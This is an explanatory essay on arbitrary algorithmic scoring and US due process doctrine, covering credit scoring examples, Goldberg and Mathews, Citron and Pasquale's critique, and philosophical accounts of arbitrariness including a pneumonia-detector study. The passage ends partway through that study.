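# Arbitrary Algorithmic Decisions and Due Process

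## How automated scoring works and what due process requires

Automated scoring uses software to turn data about a person into a score, which is a number or category that predicts or rates something about them, such as their chance of repaying a loan. Lenders, employers, landlords and insurers use scores, and so do public bodies that pay benefits or decide on parole. A decision based on a score is an automated decision if software makes or largely determines it, usually by comparing the score with a threshold.

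The due process guarantee in the United States Constitution requires government to follow fair steps and have an adequate justification before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. In *The Scored Society*, the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale (2014) drew on that tradition to argue that people should be able to challenge the scores used to sort them. Much of the debate since then concerns arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions that can be criticized for lacking an adequate reason or rule. How widely that criticism applies depends on how people build scores and what the law already requires of those who use them.

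### From application to refusal

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish three ways software can automate a decision. An agency can write its existing eligibility rules into code. A school can train software to reproduce the grades that teachers gave to past essays. A lender can search its records for patterns that predict repayment and use them to decide new applications.

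Take an invented lender that does the last of these. It has records of 50,000 old loans, and it knows which borrowers defaulted within two years. A standard statistical procedure, logistic regression, finds the weights that make those recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose it yields this formula:

z = −2.5 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year) + 1.5 × (share of credit limit in use) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

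chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant has missed one payment, uses 60% of her credit limit and has held her job for four years. Her z is −1.2, and her score is a 23% chance of default. The lender refuses everyone at 20% or above, so it refuses her.

Only the four numbers in the first line came from the data. People at the lender chose everything else: which old loans to use, which facts about borrowers to include, the shape of the formula, the 20% threshold, and the decision to predict default within two years rather than, say, one late payment. Barocas and colleagues observe that this changes what decision makers debate. Under older methods, they debated how much each criterion should count. Once software sets the weights, they are mostly left to debate what to predict, and organisations often choose a target because its data are easy to get. Police forces that want to predict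 crime commonly predict arrests, although many crimes lead to no arrest.

### Accuracy, and what it leaves open

Accuracy is the share of a system's predictions that turn out to be correct. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. Each repaid loan earns the lender $1,000, and each default costs it $5,000. If a prediction of default counts as a "positive", a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

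| | Refuse at 30% or above | Refuse at 20% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 140 | 165 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false positive) | 100 | 175 |
| Approved, repays | 700 | 625 |
| Approved, defaults (false negative) | 60 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 79% |
| Lender's gain | $400,000 | $450,000 |

The stricter threshold is less accurate but more profitable, because a default costs the lender five times what a good loan brings in. A lender that picks the 20% threshold is therefore putting profit ahead of accuracy. Its defence is an instrumental justification, meaning that the method serves the aims of whoever uses it. The applicant with the 23% score is one of the 100 people whom the lender refuses at the 20% threshold but would approve at 30%. Although 75 of them would repay, the lender refuses them all because it expects to lose $50,000 on them as a group.

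The system's accuracy, whether 79% or 84%, doesn't show whether the lender was right to refuse her. The refusal may have been correct, or it may have been one of two kinds of mistake. The first is an error in her data. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with a similar name, her true score is 12% and she should have had the loan under either threshold. She could prove this with a bank statement. The second is that her data is correct but she would have repaid anyway. Nobody can prove this on the day of the decision, and the lender will probably never discover it, because a person who gets no loan has no chance to repay one. The table can show false positives only because the example is invented.

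The error rate also depends on which applicants are counted. At the 20% threshold, the system is wrong about 21% of all applicants, but 51% of those it refuses would have repaid.

More data would help, up to a point. Barocas and colleagues describe a highly skilled driver who pays a high insurance premium because she owns a bright red sports car, a type that has many accidents. An insurer that puts a recording device in her car can set her premium more precisely, but only by comparing her recordings with those of other drivers, so it still judges her as part of a group, though a smaller one. They also say that typical deployed models score between 0.7 and 0.8 on a measure called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the predicted outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5.

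### The interest that due process protects

A refused borrower who brings a due process claim must show that a government deprived them of a protected interest before a court will consider whether the score was any good. The Fifth Amendment restrains the federal government and the Fourteenth restrains the states, and both protect only life, liberty and property. According to GPO's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), part of the annotated Constitution that the Government Publishing Office issues, a benefit counts as property only if the person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and not merely a desire for it. That claim must come from an independent source, such as a state law or an established understanding. A teacher at a public university had no such claim to another year when a one-year contract ran out, but a professor at a public college did have a claim to continued employment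 because the existing understandings there amounted to tenure.

This line produces awkward results for some uses of scores. A state must follow proper procedures to revoke parole, because the person on parole already has a liberty to lose, but it can deny a prisoner's application for parole without them unless the law creates an entitlement to release. Official labels are another hard case. When police gave shopkeepers a list of "active shoplifters" that included a man's name and photograph, the Supreme Court held in 1976 that damage to his reputation alone was not a loss of liberty. Five years earlier it had struck down a scheme for posting people as "excessive drinkers" without a hearing, but that label also barred them from places that served alcohol. A damaging government score would presumably need a similar consequence before the Constitution required a hearing.

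Procedural due process requires the state to follow fair steps before it takes away a protected interest. The most important are notice and a chance to be heard by someone impartial. Two cases about benefits still provide the framework for deciding how elaborate the hearing must be.

### *Goldberg* and *Mathews*

The first case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), came from New York City, where twenty people had lost welfare payments or were about to. A caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility discussed them with the recipient, and a supervisor reviewed the caseworker's recommendation. A letter then gave the recipient the reasons for ending aid and seven days to ask a higher official for a review on paper. If that official agreed that aid should end, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing afterwards and receive back pay if they won. Justice William Brennan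 wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that the review before payments stopped was inadequate and the full hearing came too late, because ending aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

So the hearing had to come first. The recipient must receive notice with detailed reasons and be allowed to speak to the decision maker in person, question adverse witnesses and bring her own lawyer. The decision maker must be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and state reasons. Brennan thought written statements were an unrealistic substitute because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively and could not adapt a letter to the points that seemed to concern the official reading it.

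Three justices dissented. Hugo Black objected that the government would now have to keep paying people it believed ineligible, with little hope of recovering the money, and that the majority had based its ruling only on its own sense of fairness.

Six years later the Court drew back. George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, the state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and it wrote to him that his disability had ended. He disagreed by letter and lost his benefits. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but the wait from cut-off to decision was more than a year. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), writing for the Court in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, held that the Constitution did not entitle him to a hearing beforehand, and set out three factors for deciding such cases:

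- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away in error, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so Powell judged the private interest weaker than in *Goldberg*. He also thought the risk of error was lower, because these decisions are usually based on medical reports and seldom on whether a witness is truthful. Extra hearings would also cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. Brennan, now in dissent, called the assumption of limited hardship speculative. Eldridge's home had gone into foreclosure, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

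*Mathews* remains the general test for civil cases. According to LSU Law's course notes *Mathews and the Modern World*, the Court never overruled *Goldberg* but eventually confined it to its facts.

The factor about error matters most for scoring. Powell wrote that the rules follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which is close to how an engineer evaluates a model. A hypothetical example illustrates the reasoning, though the Court did no such calculation. Suppose a prior hearing would reduce wrongful terminations from 5 in 100 to 3 in 100, and each one costs a recipient $6,000. Hearings for 100 people would then prevent $12,000 of harm. If they cost $40,000, the calculation weighs against requiring them. Powell did say that cost alone cannot control the outcome, but an agency that can show its software errs less often than its caseworkers did still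 has a good argument under this factor. A recipient whose own case is among the remaining errors has no obvious reply within the same calculation.

Powell was warier of figures than the test might suggest. The parties had given him reversal rates ranging from 58.6%, counting only appealed reconsideration decisions, to 3.3% overall. The rates differed because their denominators did, as in the loan table. He remarked that "bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of whether a process is fair. "Error" also had a fairly definite meaning in Eldridge's case, because whether he could work in May 1972 was a fact that doctors could examine. A score that predicts what someone will do in two years' time can't yet be checked against the outcome, so a hearing can correct the inputs but can do much less about the forecast.

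In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised the test for focusing on technique at the expense of value. He wanted the Court to consider the different theories of value that the due process clause reflects. The Court has at times recognised one such value. GPO notes that some decisions stress the dignity of being able to defend one's interests, even when the defence cannot change the result. This would be a reason to hold a hearing even if a score were perfectly accurate, but it has no clear place among the test's three factors.

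### Challenging the rule itself

Eldridge's claim was procedural because he wanted a hearing on whether he met the disability standard and did not ask the Court to find the standard itself irrational. Substantive due process requires a state action to have an adequate justification, whatever steps were followed. Barocas and colleagues use the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. If a state agency awarded benefits that way, a careful hearing on whether an applicant's shoes were red would not fix the problem, which is that the rule has no sensible connection to any public purpose. For most economic and welfare rules, however, courts ask only whether the rule is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and governments usually meet that test. A score that predicts its target even modestly well would often be enough.

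The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets a stricter check on agencies by having federal courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had dropped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court sent the decision back, partly because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. An agency must look at the relevant data, deal with the important aspects of the problem and explain how the facts led to its choice. Judges assess the explanation the agency gave when it acted, and they may not replace a reasonable policy with one they prefer.

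Under this standard, an agency that adopted a scoring formula would have to explain why it chose that target and that threshold. An accuracy figure could be part of the explanation, but the agency would still need to have considered questions such as whether the formula predicts what matters under the statute. The Act covers federal agencies, and many states have comparable laws for their own.

### Private lenders and employers

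None of this helps the woman with the 23% score, because the Fourteenth Amendment, in the words of the Supreme Court that GPO quotes, "erects no shield against merely private conduct". Justice John Marshall Harlan put the principle more sharply in 1963, when he counted among a person's protected freedoms the freedom "to be irrational, arbitrary, capricious, even unjust in his personal relations". A bank's decisions are unlike personal relations, but the same limit applies to them, and a private employer that rejects a candidate on a score owes no constitutional hearing either.

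Due process can also limit a private party that uses the state's power. Courts have required some form of procedure before a creditor can use the legal system to garnish wages or have officials seize goods bought on instalments. The lender in the example could therefore refuse an application for a poor reason without raising a constitutional issue, but it would face due process limits if it later used the courts to garnish a borrower's wages.

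Barocas and colleagues doubt that competition is enough reason to leave private firms alone. They report the argument that competition should punish bad rules, since a lender that turns away good borrowers loses them to a rival, but they reply that people expect reasons from whoever controls a loan or a job, whether or not they can try elsewhere. Where the law requires private firms to give reasons, the duty comes from legislation, such as credit reporting statutes in the United States and data protection law in Europe.

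## Citron and Pasquale's case for checking scores

Citron first applied due process to software used by government, which the Constitution binds. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she examined the computer systems that American agencies used to grant and end welfare benefits, find parents who owed child support and keep suspected terrorists off planes. She argued that programmers often change the law by accident when they turn it into code, and that outsiders cannot see the change. *The Scored Society* extended her concern to private credit scores. Credit scores are not based on a published law that anyone could compare with the code, so it is harder to say what makes a score arbitrary.

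### Benefit rules rewritten as code

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. When they apply the rule to someone, they normally give that person notice and a chance to be heard. Citron observed that an automated benefits system both makes and applies rules, yet escapes both procedures. The programmer's version of the rule governs every case, although the public never commented on it, and a hearing is of little use if nobody can say which version the software applied.

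A rule can change when programmers translate it into code. Federal law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer who doesn't know benefits law and prefers yes-or-no questions may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Everyone covered by an exception would then lose food stamps they were entitled to.

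That example is hypothetical, but Citron also reported real ones. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form made applicants choose their status from a menu that had no entry for relatives applying on a child's behalf, although state law let them apply. The form was the only way to apply, and caseworkers could not override it. Florida agreed to fix the form when it settled a lawsuit. New York City's system left a category of battered immigrants off its food stamp menu until a federal court ordered the city to correct it. These refusals were arbitrary in a fairly exact sense, because an existing rule favoured the applicant and the software did not follow it.

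Such errors are hard to prove afterwards. The systems in Colorado and Texas had no audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Hearing officers also tend to assume that a computer is right. An expert could explain the code to them, but Citron expected courts to refuse the expense under *Mathews*. Suppose it costs $300,000 to work out what a system does, and one coding error has cost 400 people $6,000 each. The expert would cost fifty times what is at stake in one recipient's hearing, though the same work would recover $2.4 million across all 400. Powell's test considers cases in general, so a court could weigh the expert's fee against the total recovered, but it has little occasion to do so in a hearing about one person's benefits.

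Citron proposed moving part of the work of finding errors away from individual hearings. Agencies would build in audit trails that nobody can alter, and policy experts would design test cases to run through the software. She called this an inquisitorial model of quality control because officials would look for errors themselves instead of waiting for recipients to find them.

Colorado's later history suggests how long a faulty system can last. According to NCLEJ, a legal advocacy organisation that worked on the case, the state launched its benefits system too early, causing massive delays and lost benefits. A lawsuit in 2004 led to a court order for faster processing, emergency help and better notices. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) records that the state still uses the system to determine eligibility. The Georgetown Center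 on Poverty and Inequality's *Colorado Seizes the Moment to Rebuild a People-Centered Benefits System* (2026) reports that county workers might have to go through 80 screens for one moderately complex application, copying data by hand. These newer complaints mostly concern delay and cost, so they provide little evidence about whether the code still departs from the law.

### The argument of *The Scored Society*

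Citron and Pasquale use credit scoring as a case study, but they mean their conclusions to reach other scores that affect people's prospects. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scores influence who gets loans, jobs, housing and insurance.
2. Scorers keep their methods secret, so neither the people they score nor regulators can check them.
3. The evidence that has come out suggests that some scores are arbitrary and that scoring disadvantages women and minorities.
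4. Companies will not correct this by themselves, because their duty is to process data efficiently and not to be fair.
5. Anyone with this much power over people's lives should be accountable in something like the way that due process makes governments accountable.

Citron and Pasquale conclude that regulators should test scoring systems and that people should have a real chance to challenge their scores. They do not claim that the Constitution already requires this, and they accept that the credit bureaus and FICO, which produces credit scores, are not part of the state. They want new laws and more active regulators to bring the values of due process into private scoring.

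The first of their three complaints is opacity. FICO publishes the relative weight of broad categories such as "credit utilization", the share of a credit limit in use, but borrowers cannot find out whether using 25% of the limit is better or worse than using 15%. Bureaus also disclose a few "key factors" behind a score. One such factor, "too many revolving accounts", is also common among people with high scores, and the borrower cannot tell how much it mattered. In *The Credit Scoring Conundrum*, Pasquale adds that opacity does political harm, because people who do not know that a company has labelled them "unreliable" or "high medical cost" can't organise with others who have the same label.

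The third complaint is disparate impact, where a practice puts one group at a disadvantage whether or not anybody intended it. A formula that gives low marks to migrant work or low-paid service jobs will do this if most of those workers belong to racial minorities. Citron and Pasquale cite a lawsuit in which customers accused the insurer Allstate of using credit scoring that discriminated against about five million African-American and Hispanic people. Allstate settled for a multi-million-dollar sum and let the plaintiffs' experts criticise and refine its future models. The settlement did not establish that the accusation was true, but it showed that an insurer could open its model to outside experts.

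They also see a problem in the outcomes used to judge scores. If discrimination makes it harder for a group to earn money, its members will pay more bills late, and a scoring model will treat those late payments as neutral evidence of unreliability. The model may predict late payments well and still penalize people for the effects of earlier discrimination.

### What conflicting scores can prove

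The second complaint, that credit scores are arbitrary, relies mainly on one figure. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. Citron and Pasquale reason that these gaps suggest a substantial proportion of the scores were arbitrary, unless the bureaus had different and undisclosed aims.

Another possible explanation is that the bureaus held different data. Suppose one bureau never received the report of the missed payment that helped give the invented lender's applicant her 23% score. Using that bureau's file, the lender would approve her with the same formula.

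A footnote in the paper points towards this explanation, quoting a magazine report that after the bureaus adopted a shared scoring system called VantageScore, "70% of the dispersion remains". If all three were by then using the same formula, differences between their files must have caused most of the spread, and differences between formulas only about 30% of it. To show that the formulas were at fault, a study would have to give them identical data, as researchers have since done with other models.

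If the bureaus' scores differed because they held different data, the result would still be unacceptable to the borrower. From 1995 the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a score of at least 660 for a loan to count as "prime". Someone with 640 at one bureau and 690 at another would meet or miss that threshold depending on which bureau the lender asked, which has nothing to do with how likely they are to repay. But the remedy in that case would be fuller files and a right to correct them, and inspecting the formula would do little good. Agreement between the bureaus would not have proved their scores sound either, because they could all have relied on the same irrelevant trait, such as shoe colour.

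Their other piece of evidence is an anecdote from a finance blog. In 2010, at a time of widespread foreclosure fraud, campaigners urged American homeowners to make the companies collecting their mortgage payments prove they had a right to the money. One homeowner who followed the instructions on a campaign website reportedly lost 40 points from his credit score. Citron and Pasquale think a sensible system would have rewarded him for seeking accurate information. The story does not establish that his enquiry caused the drop. They admit a single case may be an outlier, but add that complaints about credit scoring had been building for twenty years.

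Even if the story is true, a bureau could reply that people who ask who owns their mortgage are, on average, closer to default than people who don't. The bureau may well be right, since homeowners facing foreclosure had the most reason to ask. The objection would then have to be that asking a reasonable question should not count against anyone, even if it helps to predict default. This differs from the complaint about the bureaus, which was that two scores for the same person could not both be right.

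The case of CompuCredit, a credit card company, is a better-documented example of the same issue. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued the company over an undisclosed scoring model. According to the FTC's complaint, CompuCredit had cut people's credit after they used their cards for certain purchases, including marriage counselling, therapy and tyre repairs. Such purchases could plausibly predict default, because divorce and old cars are expensive. Citron and Pasquale present the case as a precedent for using the FTC's power against unfair practices. The precedent is limited because the company agreed to an order, so no court had to decide whether a similar model would have been acceptable if disclosed.

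Edith Ramirez, then chair of the FTC, gave this worry its best-known name in a 2013 speech. She warned of "arbitrariness-by-algorithm", meaning that companies may turn people down because of correlations rather than anything they have done or will do. She was concerned about people who look like bad risks on paper but are not. These include the 75 good borrowers whom the invented lender turned away between its two thresholds, and some of the people refused by any predictive system that makes mistakes.

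Citron and Pasquale adopt Ramirez's phrase, but they never define "arbitrary". They apply the word to scores that disagree and to scores that punish responsible behaviour, and they borrow her use of it for people misjudged by correlation. They usually name "fairness and accuracy" together as what checks should protect. A reader who cares only about accuracy could accept much of what they propose, since audits and corrections should make scores more accurate. They explain elsewhere in the paper why they think accurate scores need checking too.

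### Why a good prediction may not be enough

One reason to check scores is that a score can cause the outcome it predicts. For example, two borrowers in identical circumstances might each borrow $10,000 and be able to spare $2,000 a year for interest. A lender scores one as safe and charges 10%, or $1,000 a year. It scores the other as risky and charges 25%, or $2,500. The second borrower falls behind and defaults, as the score predicted. If the lender had swapped the scores, the first borrower would have defaulted instead. The scores would be 100% accurate either way, so their accuracy cannot show that the lender had any reason to treat the two borrowers differently.

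Citron and Pasquale infer that a score with this kind of effect needs a moral justification and cannot be defended merely as a description. They also imagine the effect spreading from one score to another. A graduate fails to find a job, which lowers the "employability" score that other employers consult. She takes part-time work at a fast food restaurant, her credit score falls as a result, and the low score makes full-time work even harder to find.

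The paper does not establish how common this is. It cites legal writing about subprime loans but no measurements. A lender would say that its risky borrowers were already more likely to default and that the higher rate only added to the risk. Someone could test this by offering similar borrowers different rates and comparing how many default. The paper's argument also applies better to loan prices than to refusals, because a person who gets no loan cannot default on it.

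Citron and Pasquale's next reason draws on a contrast between two aims in artificial intelligence. The engineering aim is to get a task done, such as keeping defaults low, by whatever method works. The cognitive aim is to build systems that work as a human mind does. They say that people usually judge scoring only by the engineering aim, and they want the cognitive aim considered too, so that someone asks whether a score is fair to the person it describes. The contrast suits that purpose only loosely, since a system that imitated a prejudiced loan officer would work like a human mind and still be unfair. Their practical demand that a human reviewer be able to respond to serious concerns about a score is clearer.

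Citron and Pasquale's last reason for checking scores is the power that scorers hold. They compare scorers to governments, because scorers decide who is worthy of financial backing, and warn of "a new feudal order of unaccountable reputational intermediaries". They add that the scoring business depends heavily on state support for housing finance. This part of the argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate scorer, because a ruler who decides well should still be accountable to the people. But it would hold private companies to a stricter standard than American constitutional law does, and it will not persuade someone who thinks firms may choose their customers for any lawful reason. It is most persuasive for credit bureaus, because borrowers do not choose which bureau keeps a file on them and cannot take their business elsewhere.

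### The proposed checks

Citron and Pasquale divide scoring into four stages and propose different rights at each.

| Stage | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Gathering data | People may see, dispute and correct their data and learn where it came from, once a firm holds data on more than 2,000 people |
| Calculating the score | The method is public by default, with closed expert review where a trade secret deserves protection |
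| Passing the score on | People receive notice when a firm sends their score or data to someone else |
| Using the score | Scoring systems need a licence and audits in critical settings such as employment, insurance and health care |

Citron and Pasquale chose notice for the third stage partly because American courts might treat a limit on sharing scores as a limit on speech under the First Amendment, whereas a duty to notify only adds speech. They expected the fourth stage, licensing, to be the most controversial. Private bodies licensed by a government agency would issue the licences and could keep some data out of scoring. Data brokers were selling lists of rape victims, people with AIDS and parents who had lost a child in a car crash, and a licensing body could make sure that no one's score depended on being on such a list, even if the list improved the predictions. This is one of the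 few proposals in the paper that clearly puts something else ahead of accuracy.

For credit scores, the FTC would carry out the testing. Its technologists would see the data, the source code and the programmers' notes, and would run both expected and unexpected scenarios through the system. A tester could submit two files that differ only in whether a payment went to a therapist or a supermarket, and see whether the scores differ. The FTC would audit most systems twice a year. It would then publish an assessment of arbitrary results, mistaken labels, harm to privacy and effects on protected groups, with recommendations.

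A test of this kind can show that therapy lowers a score, but the tester still needs a standard for deciding whether it should. The FTC has a partial standard, under which a practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because this definition does not mention arbitrariness, the FTC could object to an accurate score that did enough harm, but not to a senseless one that did very little.

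Individuals would get audit trails, as in Citron's earlier proposal, but these would record the correlations and inferences behind each score. The woman with the 23% score would learn how much the missed payment had counted against her, and could dispute the payment if it was not hers. Otherwise, she would understand the refusal better but have no obvious ground to challenge it.

Citron and Pasquale also suggest interactive modelling, which lets people see how a change in their circumstances would affect their score. In their example, a woman has a bill that is 30 days overdue. She could pay it now with a payday loan at a very high interest rate, or work overtime and pay it in about 40 days, when it would be 70 days overdue. If software showed her that her score would fall by 100 points once the bill was 60 days overdue, she would probably take the loan, but she would be more likely to wait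 if the fall were only five points.

This would show her how to get a better result, but it is not contestation, because it gives her no way to argue that the penalty is unreasonable. The paper makes a comparison with Canada's online test for permanent residence. Would-be immigrants could enter their details and see where they stood, but some people over sixty could do "everything right" and still not reach the required points, with no way to change that.

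Credit bureaus change their formulas, so they may not be able to say how an unpaid bill will affect a score next month. Citron and Pasquale reply that the bureaus could use old versions of their software to show how it would have affected the score on, for example, three past dates. They also suggest creating a public credit score and testing it first on an experimental set of loans. If it predicted as well as the private scores, the industry would find it harder to argue that good scoring depends on secrecy.

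### Gaming, trade secrets and discrimination

The industry's main objection is that people would game a published formula. Citron and Pasquale concede part of this. If everyone knew that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, people desperate for a loan would arrange to have four, and the number would no longer predict much. But they argue that most credit signals are hard to fake, unlike the links that website owners create to climb search rankings. A borrower who pays every bill on time for five years to raise their score has become the kind of customer the lender wanted. The objection is therefore much stronger against factors that merely accompany good credit than against factors that are part of it.

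The other worry is that without trade secrecy, a company may not invest in a better formula because rivals could copy it. Citron and Pasquale answer that lenders want to avoid defaults and will keep paying for good scores, that the commercial advantage probably comes from having more data, and that secrecy stops outsiders from improving on existing systems. The first answer doesn't fully address the worry, because lenders may well want better scores while each scoring company waits for another to pay for the research.

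Citron and Pasquale's fallback is confidential review, in which the FTC or neutral experts inspect the system and keep what they learn to themselves. This deals with both objections, though a refused borrower would have to trust an expert's account of a formula she could not see. Interactive modelling is harder to reconcile with secrecy. The invented lender's formula contains four numbers, and anyone with exact scores for four suitably chosen files could work out all of them. A real formula with hundreds of variables would take far more queries. Rounded scores or old versions of the software would make copying harder, but borrowers would also learn less from them.

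Citron and Pasquale relied on the law professor Tal Zarsky's 2013 argument that governments could usually reveal what kinds of data their predictive systems use at little risk to society. Zarsky responded to them in 2014 with *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society*, which concentrated on discrimination and asked what exactly is wrong when a score causes it. Their rejoinder, *Promoting Innovation While Preventing Discrimination*, clarified the argument about discrimination but said that this was only one of several grounds for their critique, and that existing legal doctrines might be unable to deal with the others. They needed to make this point because, if discrimination were the only wrong, a score that misjudged people at random would be beyond criticism as long as it misjudged every group equally often.

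### How their views developed

Citron returned to government systems with the law professor Ryan Calo in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020). They wrote that, in the failures she had described in 2008, agencies short of money had automated largely to contain costs, and programmers had mostly coded rules wrongly by mistake or through inattention. Their main argument was broader than her earlier one. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and judgement, so an agency that hands its decisions to software it cannot explain undermines the reason for giving it that power. Better notices and hearings would not fully answer this objection.

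Pasquale has since called for a stronger role for human judgement. He argues that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, a person facing an automated government decision should be able to explain their case, have a human decide it, receive an explanation and appeal. He also opposes letting governments persuade people to sign away these rights in exchange for a faster process. *The Scored Society* had proposed a weaker requirement, under which software could produce the score as long as a human could review it.

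Scoring systems have also changed since Citron and Pasquale first criticised them. Hurley and Adebayo's *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data* describes companies that combine ordinary credit records with thousands of details about where people shop and whom they know online. The companies say this could bring credit to millions of people whom older scores leave out. Using so much data would also make the audit trail very long and fill it with items that have no intuitive connection to repaying a loan.

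Benefits agencies may be heading the same way. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, reports that one understaffed state agency tried an AI system and claimed that the system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog of claims in a month. In Florida in 2005, a lawyer could compare the online form with the statute and point to the missing menu entry. A system that has inferred the rules itself may have no such entry, and the agency would have to test the system to find out which rules it had learned.

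## What makes a decision arbitrary

Citron and Pasquale wanted regulators to look for arbitrary scores, but they applied the word to several different faults. Critics of automated decisions use it in at least five senses. They may mean that:

- the person affected could not have predicted the decision;
- no rule constrained the decider;
- the method is ill-suited to the decider's own aim;
- no reason relevant to the person's case supports the decision;
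- an accident in how developers built the model settled the result.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman (2022) examine several of these meanings. They conclude that when refused applicants complain of arbitrariness, the complaint is best understood to mean that the method doesn't serve the decider's own aim.

A decision can be arbitrary in one sense but not in another, as five cases show. A lender hands out loans by lottery. A manager hires only people who wear purple shoelaces. Software that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia gives a scan a high score because the image contains the word PORTABLE. Another lender charges people more interest if they buy generic brands, because its records show that such people default more often. Finally, a very accurate model predicts who will repay a loan, but nobody, including the people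 who made it, can explain its predictions.

### Predictable decisions and decisions by rule

People plan around the decisions they expect, and Barocas and colleagues argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that inconsistent decisions make this impossible. But whether people can predict a decision depends on what they know. Anyone who has noticed the manager's interest in shoelaces can easily foresee his choices, which would baffle everyone else. The generic-brand rate would surprise most shoppers, even though the software would always give the same answer for the same file. In both cases, publishing the rule would remove the surprise but would not improve the rule.

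A decision can be unpredictable but well reasoned. Creel and Hellman imagine an employer who interviews three candidates with the qualifications she advertised, realises she had misunderstood what the job needs, and hires someone quite different. Nobody could have predicted her choice, but she had a reason for it.

The complaint that no rule constrained the decider is an old one about governments. In *Arbitrariness*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (2014) describes arbitrary government as rule by the mere will of the rulers. Software seldom fits that description, because it applies a fixed procedure to everyone. Creel and Hellman point out that even a selection procedure that uses chance follows a rule at a more general level. None of the five cases is arbitrary in this sense, except that the unexplained model would be if a rule has to be one that somebody can understand.

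However, software can consistently apply the wrong rule. Florida's online benefits form gave every applicant the same menu, but that menu departed from state law. An employer can also make decisions inconsistent by accepting the software's ranking for some applicants and ignoring it for others.

Rules do not guarantee sensible results. Barocas and colleagues describe an automated assessment that decided who qualified for a state-provided carer. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee. Conversely, a decision-maker with wide discretion may not be acting arbitrarily. A 1977 British statute allows judges to enforce certain terms in consumer contracts only if the terms are "fair and reasonable", and leaves them to work out what that means. Endicott thinks Parliament was wise to give judges this power, and that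 such a power is not arbitrary where there is good reason for judges to have it.

### Serving the decider's own aim

Creel and Hellman reach their preferred meaning of "arbitrary" by elimination. A lender's refusal might be unreasonable because it is bad for the public, the applicant or the lender. If the lender breaks a duty it owes to the public or the applicant, the wrong is the breach of duty, and calling the refusal arbitrary adds nothing. They therefore judge arbitrariness by the lender's own interests. On this reading, the shoelace rule is arbitrary if the manager wants good workers. The loan lottery is arbitrary if the lender wants profit, but not if it wants to give everyone an equal chance.

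On this view, a method is judged by its results over all the cases it decides. The woman with the 23% score might well have repaid a loan, but the hypothetical lender profits more from the stricter threshold that excludes her, so refusing her serves its aim. To show that the lender acted arbitrarily, she would need to identify a method that would have served the lender better.

Taken literally, that test means a profit-seeking lender would be acting arbitrarily if it knowingly chose the looser threshold, which is less profitable but more accurate. Endicott's discussion of two court cases suggests why this goes too far. In 2008 the Indian government gave out mobile phone frequencies first come, first served at 2001 prices, hoping to attract companies that would bring coverage to rural areas. The Supreme Court of India held in 2012 that this was arbitrary, largely because an auction would have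 served the public better. The Supreme Court of Canada had reasoned similarly in 2011 about the federal government's refusal to renew a legal exemption for a Vancouver clinic where people could use illegal drugs under supervision. It found that the clinic saved lives without undermining public safety, and concluded that the refusal was arbitrary.

Endicott objects that both courts treated a policy as arbitrary because it was worse than an alternative, which would let judges strike down any policy they thought second best. Later in 2012 the Indian court said that the constitution did not require auctions. If Endicott is right, a method is not arbitrary just because a better one is available. Neither he nor Creel and Hellman say how much worse than the best available method it must be to count as arbitrary.

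### The pneumonia detector

Creel and Hellman add that a decision-maker should be judged on the evidence it had. If good evidence supported a tool that later failed, using it was not arbitrary. The pneumonia detector is a useful test of this standard because it comes from a real experiment.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They tested the networks on new scans from those two systems and from a third in Indiana. A network trained on scans from both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those systems but only 0.815 on the Indiana scans.

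Part of the better result came from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospital systems. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH scans. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without using the images, had an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily have used this shortcut, since another network that the researchers trained to identify a scan's source was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two systems.

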